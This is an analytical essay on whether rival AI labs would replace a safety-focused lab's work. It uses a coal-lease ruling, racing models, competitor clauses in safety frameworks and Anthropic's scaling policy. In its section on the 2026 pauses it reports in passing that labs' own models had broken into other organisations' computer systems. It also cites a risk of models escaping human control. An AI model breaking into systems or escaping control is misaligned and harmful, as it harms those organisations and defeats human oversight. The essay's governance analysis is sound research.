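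A federal appeals court rejected the argument in a case about four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases covered about two billion tons of coal and would extend the life of two mines that together produced nearly a fifth of the country's supply. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The Bureau of Land Management, which grants such leases, concluded that refusing them would make no appreciable difference to national emissions. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Judge Briscoe (2017) held that this conclusion had no support in the agency's evidence and contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

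The agency had reasoned that electricity use would grow with the population and that coal would remain the country's largest source of power, so demand for coal would not fall, whatever happened to supply. The court called this a "long logical leap". A forecast that people will burn a lot of coal doesn't show that they will burn the same amount if it becomes more expensive. Anthropic's argument that powerful AI is coming regardless has a similar gap. Even if AI would advance quickly without the company, rivals might not have done all of its work.

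The agency also undermined its own case by writing that replacement coal would probably cost more and do more environmental damage. The point about damage resembles the claim that a safety-motivated lab's rivals are more dangerous than it is (*R* > *L* in the net-risk formula). But if the replacement costs more, buyers will want less of it, so the fraction falls below 1. Likewise, a defender who says that Anthropic's rivals would have done the same work less efficiently gives a reason to think they would have done less of it.

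Government projections quoted by the court give a rough idea of how far below 1 the fraction for coal might be. In a scenario with high mining and transport costs, coal in 2030 was 52% more expensive than in the main forecast and the country used 16% less of it. With low costs, coal was 29% cheaper and use was 7% higher. Dividing the change in use by the change in price gives a demand elasticity of about −0.3 in the first case and −0.24 in the second. Suppose that other mines would supply 1% more coal for each 1% rise in price (an assumption, not a figure from the case). With a demand elasticity of −0.3, the formula for customers gives 1 / (1 + 0.3), or about 0.77, so other mines would replace about three-quarters of the lost coal. The remaining quarter or so would have emitted about 88 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, before subtracting emissions from the gas that power stations would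 burn instead.

These elasticities come from a model's forecasts, not from observing how a real market responded to a mine closing. The court ruled that the agency had to give evidence for the fraction it used, but did not estimate one itself. It left the leases in place while the agency revised its analysis, and mining had already begun under three of them by the time of the hearing. The environmental groups had not given evidence for their own claims about replacement when they first objected, and the court did not require the agency to use a particular economic model. The ruling's standard of argument still applies well to AI, because someone who relies on complete replacement has chosen the most extreme value in the normal range and ought to have a reason for it. Coal is an easier case than AI because one ton is much like another and buyers can see the price, yet the agency still had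 trouble defending its number.

### One hire, one model, one lab or all of them

The fraction also depends on whether the comparison removes one researcher, the whole lab or a single model. If one researcher turns down a job at Anthropic, the company can offer it to the next applicant, so most of the replacement happens inside the lab. If the whole lab had never existed, rivals could have hired its researchers, bought its chips and approached its investors. If the lab skips or delays a model, it keeps its researchers, chips and investors, and rivals can take over only its customers.

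UA.News reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, while smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, which would affect customers more directly than a pause in training.

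The engineers who moved still worked for Anthropic, so rivals gained no researchers from the move. Investors don't seem to have fled either, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The supply-and-demand argument therefore suggests that rivals would take over very little of the work that Anthropic postponed for six weeks, even if they would have done most of Anthropic's work if it had never existed. A two-year pause might be different, because staff and investors could lose patience and leave.

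The other extreme is to remove every leading lab at once. Suppose three labs do 10 units of frontier work each. If one of them had never existed, other companies would have done 8 of its 10 units, a fraction of 0.8. If none of the three had existed, other companies would have done only 6 of the 30 units, a fraction of 0.2. The fraction is lower in the second case because only smaller companies remain, without the two large labs that could have taken the place of a single missing one.

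Judging the labs together rather than one at a time can reverse the verdict. Suppose also that every 10 units of work add 8 units of risk, whoever does them, and that each lab's safety benefit lowers risk by 2 units. Given that the other two labs exist, each lab changes total risk by 8 − 6.4 − 2 = −0.4. All three together change it by 24 − 4.8 − 6 = +13.2. The founders of each lab could therefore correctly say that their company had slightly lowered risk, even though the three companies together had greatly increased it.

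The right figure depends on who is deciding. The founders of one lab control only that lab, so they should use 0.8. A government considering a law for every frontier developer should use 0.2, and so should labs negotiating a joint slowdown. Such a law would apply to the lab's rivals too, so the argument that others would do the work anyway is not a good reason to oppose it.

### At founding or today

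Removing Anthropic in 2021 and removing it today are different comparisons. If it closed tomorrow, rivals could hire thousands of experienced people and compete for chips that manufacturers have already made. The supply of both is nearly fixed in the short run, so the displacement fraction could be high if rivals can afford to use both.

If Anthropic had never opened, suppliers would have had years to adjust. Some of the chips it uses may exist only because its orders encouraged manufacturers to expand, and some of its staff may have entered the field because it was hiring. Economists generally find that supply responds more over longer periods. If the supply elasticity of an input rose from 0.25 in the first year to 4 over several years, while rivals' demand elasticity stayed at −1, the displacement fraction would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Rivals can also adjust their plans over time, which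 would offset part of the fall.

In 2021, the likeliest alternative for many of the founders was to stay at OpenAI, which was already training frontier models, so a rival could probably have used their talent easily. The investors' money, however, may not have gone to AI at all. Today's shortage of chips is poor evidence for either claim, because it bears on whether rivals would take over Anthropic's computers if the company closed now, not on what would have happened if it had never been founded.

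### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies have put a version of the displacement argument into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will test and protect increasingly dangerous models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. This could allow a company to weaken its protections if a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

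The reasoning is sensible in some cases. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, expensive protections on a second model may do little to stop the attack. The money and time might achieve more elsewhere, and a careful company that spends them anyway may lose ground to the careless one. OpenAI's version also requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

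The argument about harmful use of a model assumes that a terrorist whom one company turns away will go to another, so the displacement fraction for attacks is close to 1. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold. The attacker must know that the rival's model exists and can help. Switching to it must be easy, which it may not be if the alternative is an openly published model that needs powerful computers to run. And the two models together must be no more useful than one alone. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely, since an attacker could combine models with different strengths.

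For accidents, the assumption is weaker still. A model that gives bad medical advice harms the people who use it, and weakening the protections on a second popular model exposes a second group of users. Those people would not otherwise have sought out the more dangerous product, so most of the harm is additional. The same goes for loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double that chance, and the two might make each other more dangerous. A single company's displacement fraction could therefore be near 1 for some kinds of misuse and near 0 for accidents, a difference that an average would hide.

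Companies would also have trouble checking whether the conditions hold. They may not know what protections a competitor uses, which the competitor has reasons to keep partly secret. Even testing their own models is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it had not yet established whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate how capable a rival's model is, underestimate the rival's protections, and decide it is safe to relax its own.

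Williams and colleagues' other objection applies even if every company judges its rivals correctly. If each company may relax its standards to match a weaker competitor, the least responsible one effectively sets the standard for the industry. Standards could fall suddenly, with several companies abandoning a protection soon after one does, or gradually, through changes that each look too small to matter. If each of ten decisions raised the total risk by 3%, together they would raise it by 34%. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival would slow the decline but wouldn't stop it, because OpenAI could keep lowering its standards as its rivals lowered theirs and still be slightly safer.

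The brief compares this with a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the others, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. As with the three labs, each owner alone makes little or no difference, but together they cause the illness. Williams and colleagues present the erosion of safety standards as plausible but have not measured it, and much would depend on how often companies used these clauses.

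### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic made competition a much more prominent part of its safety policy in February 2026. Its earlier policies had described protections the company would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it can't commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

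An appendix makes Anthropic's commitment to delay depend on its competitive position. The commitment covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. For now, Anthropic's test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If the company has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control. It will delay development and release until it has that argument, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". The appendix doesn't specify how many months count as significant.

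Anthropic also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It would then hold back until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, or when Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

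Displacement happens only if a competitor does more because Anthropic does less. If the competitor would train a similar model whether or not Anthropic paused, that model's risk is part of the background *B*, so having a rival close behind does not by itself make the displacement fraction high. A close rival can still weaken the case for a pause by making Anthropic's *L* smaller. Once one company has released a dangerous capability, a second model with the same capability may add less danger than the first did. Whether it does depends on the conditions in GovAI's brief.

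Anthropic's main reason for not pausing alone is that it would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, which in the formula means losing *S*. With the base case's numbers, a pause that stopped all of the lab's frontier work would remove 8 units of risk. If the lab lost its whole safety benefit, the pause would still lower risk unless rivals took over more than 60% of the work. If it kept the benefit, for example by moving its engineers to safety research, rivals would have to take over more than 80%. Rivals seem unlikely to take over either share during a short pause, because the lab keeps its staff and chips. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a long pause, when it might lose both the staff and the chips.

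The lead condition also creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic has to be well ahead before the commitment applies, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lab could speed up the whole field to gain the lead at which it had promised to slow down.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI write that Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report of unacceptable risk from a company that carries on anyway would attract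 much less attention.

They still viewed the new policy fairly positively, partly because the old promise already contained an exception for cases where competitors were less careful, and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Keeping the promise and relying on the exception would also have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to risk was small, even when it wasn't. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit what it would not do alone and to publish regular risk assessments, although the company still largely evaluates its own work.

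Later versions leave more room for a voluntary pause. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the lead condition but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, to make its models safer. When Anthropic (2026) first clarified this point in April, it explained that it had always been free to pause in such cases. The November delay shows that it is willing to hold back a model for at least six weeks. Outside the cases in the appendix, though, the company decides each time, and its decision will presumably depend on what its leaders believe rivals would do in the meantime.

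## How rivals respond to an entrant

The supply and demand formulas always give a displacement fraction between 0 and 1, because rivals in those formulas react only to prices. Real rivals also react to the new lab itself. OpenAI might train its next model sooner because Anthropic is catching up, or slow down because it no longer fears losing to someone more careless. These reactions can push the fraction below 0 or above 1.

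### Fractions below 0 and above 1

Suppose rivals would do 100 units of frontier work a year without the lab. The lab opens and does 20 units, and rivals respond by raising their total to 104. The displacement fraction is (100 − 104) / 20, or −0.2. Displacement is negative because the lab's presence makes rivals do more frontier work. In the illustrative base case (*L* = 8, *R* = 10, *S* = 2), the change in risk is then 8 + 2 − 2 = +8 units, compared with +6 if rivals had ignored the lab. The lab would need a safety benefit of 10 units to break even, which is more than its own-activity risk of 8.

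If rivals instead cut back to 76 units, the fraction is 1.2, and the lab in the base case lowers risk by 6 units. Something like this could happen if one lab's release persuaded several others to postpone theirs.

Rivals may also do the same amount of work less carefully. Measuring displacement by risk instead of by work covers both reactions. The fraction is then the amount by which the lab's presence reduces the risk from rivals' work, divided by *R*. Most models of AI races treat competitors as equally dangerous, so *R* equals *L* in calculations based on those models.

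### Why an extra team can make everyone less careful

Much of the theory of AI races starts from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

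Building a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Losing to a rival is therefore as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and as good as winning when *e* is 0.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

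*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Each new team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by taking risks.

Because only one team can win, a newcomer whose entry didn't change anyone's behaviour would simply take some victories from the others, and the displacement fraction would be 1. The loss of caution changes that. With three teams, each causes a third of the 67% risk, or about 22 percentage points. The original two now cause 44 points between them, compared with 50 before the third arrived. The newcomer adds 22 points and displaces fewer than 6, which gives a fraction of 0.25. (This is arithmetic on the model's formula; Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate it.)

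A safety-motivated lab would presumably be more careful than an ordinary newcomer. But when the same model is solved for a third team that always takes full precautions, with *μ* and *e* at 1, the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 49.9%. Each ordinary team's best safety level equals its chance of winning. The careful team wins about 4% of races, so the other two each have a 48% chance and lower their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48. If they had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 48%, so their reaction cancels nearly all of the benefit.

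The result depends on what teams know. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows, and the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67%. If teams know only their own capability, adding a team can reduce the risk, provided that capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

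An entrant could also make its rivals more careful by making it less bad for them to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose each firm pledges half of its profits, and regards that money going to good causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then effectively falls to 0.56, and the risk with three teams drops from 67% to 40%. In the paper's version, however, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so a lab can't get this benefit by signing alone.

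Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, players choose how few restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make a player more likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions. Two competitors are more dangerous than either a single developer or a larger group. With more players, slightly loosening one player's restrictions is less likely to change who wins, so each player has less reason to risk it. This result holds when winning is worth little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that a third player weakens the pressure to take risks if the most reckless player values winning less than avoiding a catastrophe, and strengthens it if that player values winning more.

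His model also gives reason to doubt that a lab can lead by example. Any player with tighter restrictions than its rivals can improve its chances by loosening them, at no extra risk, because a less restricted rival has already determined the risk. In equilibrium, everyone ends up as reckless as the most reckless player is willing to be.

### A fixed pool of resources

A new lab might make the industry more dangerous even if it takes all of its chips and researchers from rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed make a firm more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Those spent on safety make a disaster less likely once AGI arrives. In the model,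 when the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms share 100 units of resources and spend 60% of them on speed. A third firm enters and takes a third of the resources, and all three firms now spend 70% on speed. The newcomer does 23.3 units of speed work, while its rivals' speed work falls by 13.3 units, from 60 to 46.7. The displacement fraction is therefore 1 for resources but 0.57 for speed work. So a defender of Anthropic can't conclude that it displaced an equal amount of dangerous work just because it got all its chips at its rivals' expense.

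Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Below it, reaching AGI is worthwhile for the firms despite the danger, but above it they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This resembles Anthropic's argument that powerful AI is coming regardless. Every firm in such a market could correctly make that argument, even though powerful AI is coming because the firms are collectively building it.

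The effect of extra resources on safety also reverses at the critical size. More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, since each firm can spend more on both speed and safety. The effect of new investment in a safety-motivated lab may therefore depend on how many firms are already at the frontier.

According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and also lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. The paper finds this kind of entry beneficial in some environments but not all.

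Unlike a government, which can pay for a project that never wins the race, a private lab has to persuade investors that it will stay competitive. Karnofsky's case for a careful lab and Anthropic's case for itself both depend on the lab being close to the frontier. If the lab divides its resources between speed and safety much as its rivals do, it is one more firm splitting the pool, and the discouraging result applies.

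Whether a lab can convincingly commit to caution matters as well as who owns it. UChicago Harris reports that if any one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Anthropic would find it difficult to convince rivals because it can revise its safety policy, and the policy's commitment to delay applies mainly when the company has a significant lead. A rival close behind therefore can't rely on Anthropic to hold back and has little reason to slow down. The result for public entry would apply best to a private lab whose managers could not easily remove its limits on speed.

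### A model of labs racing for a prize

Gan's model of competing labs, a companion to his model of two countries, quantifies how much harder labs race when another one joins. It covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period.

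A lab's expected payoff is

*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*E* + *p*Π)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the cumulative hazard from all labs. The second factor reduces the payoff the longer the lab takes to finish, where *T* is the number of months it takes and *r* is a monthly discount rate of 0.25%. In the brackets, *E* is what the lab will be worth whether or not it leads the market, Π is the extra prize for leading it, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning that prize.

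A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on how far ahead of or behind its rivals it finishes. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^*κ*. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If one of three labs finishes a year ahead of the other two, it has a 55% chance of winning.

To see how fast the labs go, consider one lab out of *n* that is deciding whether to finish a month sooner. It gains *r* by getting its payoff earlier. It also gains *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*/*n* from better odds of winning, where *π* is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + *nE*). The cost is extra danger. Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that the industry would avoid if all the labs took one month longer. A single lab accounts for only 1/*n* of that, so hurrying costs it *V*/*n*. It keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

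*V*/*n* = *r* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*/*n*

*V* = *nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*

With three labs and *π* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083, so the labs accept another month of delay only if it would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least that much. If a common rule set the same pace for all of them, no lab could gain on another, and a reduction of 0.0025 would justify the delay. The best such rule for the labs would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

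Gan takes the 18 months, the three labs and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and chooses *κ* so that three racing labs would do the same. The 75% figure for three labs is therefore an input, while the figures for other numbers of labs are results. Gan does not report the last column, which is calculated from those results.

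| Number of labs | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe | Implied *d* of the last lab to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | – |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | about −0.4 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | about 0.3 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 1 |

Gan assumes that extra labs add no hazard by themselves, so risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% to 75%, only because labs race harder. Each of *n* labs carries 1/*n* of the hazard that the industry would have at a given pace, so a newcomer would leave the total unchanged if every lab kept the same research share. Before rivals react, then, a newcomer fits the fixed-slot case, with a displacement fraction of 1.

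The implied fraction for the third lab is about −0.4, calculated from the cumulative hazards. A 53% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.76, and a 75% risk to 1.39. The two original labs account for two-thirds of the 1.39, or 0.92, so the newcomer has raised their hazard by 0.17 and added 0.46 of its own. The fraction is −0.17 divided by 0.46.

The fourth lab has a positive fraction because the others can't speed up much more. Every lab in the model spends 5% of its computing power on safety, so research can't exceed 95%. When a fifth lab enters, the others are already at that limit, and it displaces as much hazard as it adds. It is a weak argument for joining a race that the race could hardly get worse, but the result shows that the order in which labs enter can matter a great deal.

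#### When each lab brings its own danger

Gan also considers a version in which each lab's hazard at a given pace stays the same regardless of the number of labs. A newcomer then adds danger even if nobody reacts, so the fraction starts at 0 instead of 1. In his calculations for one to five labs, total risk still rises with each added lab, but rivals react much less strongly. When his numbers are put into the new racing condition, the hazard cut that labs require for a month's delay is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. The others race slightly harder when a third lab enters, so its fraction is a little below 0, and ease off slightly when a fourth enters, so its fraction is a little above 0.

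The difference comes from how much of the danger each lab feels responsible for. In the main version, a newcomer reduces every lab's share of the hazard, so each has less reason to slow down. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave the same way, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. In the version with fixed hazards, a lab's contribution to the danger doesn't shrink when others enter. The same is true in Polborn's model, where whoever loosens restrictions furthest determines the whole risk. Someone who thinks a third frontier lab made the first two race much harder should therefore be able to explain why those two labs' carelessness came to matter less.

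The reward for being first matters in every version. If the value of a head start (*κ*) were halved, three labs in Gan's main model would spend 8% of their computing power on research and the risk would be 49%. Many customers switch easily between AI models, which would make a lead less valuable, but a lead may grow if labs use their best models to build the next ones.

### When one lab slows down

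The model also gives a displacement fraction for a lab that slows down while staying in the market. Gan has one of three labs cut its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the share the common rule would set. Its two rivals then cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had cut their shares to 0.06%, the risk would have fallen to 6%.

Converting the risks to cumulative hazard gives −ln(0.25) = 1.39 before the lab slows and −ln(0.43) = 0.84 afterwards, a fall of about 0.54. The lab's own hazard falls from 0.46, a third of 1.39, to about 0.02, which accounts for 0.44 of the total reduction. The remaining 0.10 must come from its rivals, which are also safer when the lab does less. The displacement fraction is −0.10 / 0.44, or about −0.2.

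This value is calculated from rounded figures, and the exact value in the model may be nearer −0.25. The fraction seems to be closer to zero for smaller cuts. When one lab cuts its research share only to 10%, its rivals slow down only to 46%. The value also describes a lab that slows down, which keeps its stake in the industry and some chance of the prize, unlike a lab that never existed. The −0.4 for a third lab's entry is therefore more relevant to whether a lab should exist, although both values depend on the same invented scenario.

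Gan shows that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may either speed up or slow down. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize, and in a field of several labs that makes an extra month of lead worth more, which is a reason to speed up. But each rival also expects a larger payoff and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. If the labs start out level, rivals slow down when Π/*E* is greater than *n*(*n* − 2) and speed up when it is smaller.

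With two labs the threshold is 0, so a rival always slows down a little. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five. Gan's base case has three labs and a prize worth three times *E*, exactly the threshold, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown. In a more crowded industry with the same prize, they would speed up. The displacement fraction would then be positive, and the usual fear that others will fill the gap would be justified. The same lab doing the same work could therefore have a negative fraction in an industry of three and a positive one in an industry of six.

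### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rivals must also decide when to release the systems they have trained. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing first brings a larger market share, but it also shows everyone whether the system is safe. Because the two firms use similar technology, each learns something about its own system from the other's release.

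In this model, competition can lead firms to release too early or wait too long. When testing reveals more than watching a rival's release would, a rival's early release makes a firm more eager to release early too. This can lead to a race to the bottom that neither firm would have started alone, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. When testing reveals less, a firm may prefer to let its rival take the risk and learn from the outcome. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the market moves from releasing too early to waiting too long. Once the risk is high enough, no firm releases in the first period and competition makes no difference.

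A lab that releases a new kind of product first could therefore have a positive displacement fraction for releases even if its fraction for training is negative, because rivals train more but wait to see how the product performs before releasing their own. If several rivals wait, the fraction for releases could exceed 1, but they would have to be very patient. The more valuable an early lead is, the fewer the cases in which any rival waits.

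*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful account of restraint. Its two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing, unlike Gan's labs, which choose a pace once. The safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. In what the paper calls pacing, a firm that is behind keeps racing. The leader advances a certain distance beyond the safe level, then stops until the safe level or its rival catches up. Firms that are tied can pause together.

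Self-interest alone can sustain pacing if a disaster that would end both firms' profits is likely enough. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. A lab that changed its rivals' expectations from racing to pacing could reduce their work by more than it did itself, which would give a displacement fraction above 1. A lab that convinced everyone that a race had begun could instead increase its rivals' work.

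Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, so a safety-motivated lab might influence its rivals' speed through its research as well as its example. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can build a more capable system months before anyone sees it, it can gain a large lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon pacing. But the paper only covers cases with two firms, so it doesn't show whether a third would make pacing more or less likely.

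### Evidence from people playing a race

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is one of the few tests of how people behave in such a race. Pairs of players chose between safe moves and unsafe ones that were faster and paid better. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the more unsafe moves a player chose, the closer their risk came to that maximum.

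Players often chose unsafe moves, even when the maximum risk was 90%. In 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who started the race with an unsafe move were also more likely to make others later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict how they played.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less clear. If both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26%, though this estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe move rose slightly with their lead. Race winners also tended to have played unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe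 moves are faster.

All of these findings are exploratory, and cause and effect are hard to separate when two people keep reacting to each other. The experiment also never added a third player, so it doesn't directly test what happens when a lab enters. Its firmest result could support either side of the argument about Anthropic. If rivals copy risky moves, a lab that rushes out a frontier model may speed up the others' work and have a negative fraction, but if they also copy safe moves, a visibly careful lab may make them more cautious. Critics and defenders would then have to argue about whether rivals have mostly seen Anthropic make risky moves or safe ones.

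### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic announced at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI paused again in September. An optimist could take these pauses as a sign that when one lab slows down, its rivals do too, as they do in Gan's base case.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that both companies had recently found that their own models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, so each had its own reason to stop and improve its security. The timing therefore doesn't show that one copied the other. To learn how rivals react, an observer would need to find a lab that slowed down for a reason that didn't apply to the others.

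The pauses were also too short and too limited to reveal much. A rival that plans training runs months ahead has little reason to order more chips or hire more people because a competitor stops some of its training for a few weeks. If a rival did quietly speed up, outsiders might not find out until it released a model much later, and they still wouldn't know when it would have released the model otherwise.

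Company leaders' public statements are weaker evidence still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that after Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. The leaders' support may well be sincere, but a lab could want a rule that slows everyone and still race at full speed until one exists. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also implies this, because a common limit would relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

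Anthropic's postponement of its main training run from November to January is a slightly better test, because outsiders know roughly when the delay started and when it should end. If rivals bring forward their own training or releases during those weeks, that would suggest a positive displacement fraction, while slowing down without a reason of their own would suggest a negative one. Six weeks is probably too short to distinguish either reaction from ordinary schedule changes.

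## Acceleration costs and safety benefits under replacement

Even if rivals would have done all of a lab's work, they might have done it later. The displacement fraction *d* measures how much of the work they would have done, but not when. Timing matters because a dangerous capability that arrives early leaves less time to prepare. Timing also matters for safety research, since others might have made the same discoveries a year or two later.

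### Risk from the models and risk from their timing

A lab adds risk through its own models, which it can reduce with better security and testing. It also adds risk by making dangerous capabilities arrive earlier. Security does little to reduce this acceleration cost. Even a lab that guarded its model perfectly could leave safety researchers and governments with fewer months before such models are common.

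Suppose that a certain capability would have arrived *m* months later if the lab had never existed and nobody else had done any of its work. If rivals would have done a share *d* of the work, they would have made up about the same share of the lost time. The lab then brings the capability forward by

(1 − *d*)*m* months

With *m* = 4 and *d* = 0.75, that is one month.

Assuming that the delay shrinks in proportion to the computing power restored gives only an approximate answer, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In Gan's racing model, a lab that cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 25% finishes 4.1 months later. By his formula, restoring three-quarters of the cut leaves a delay of about 0.76 months, compared with 1.03 months under the proportional assumption.

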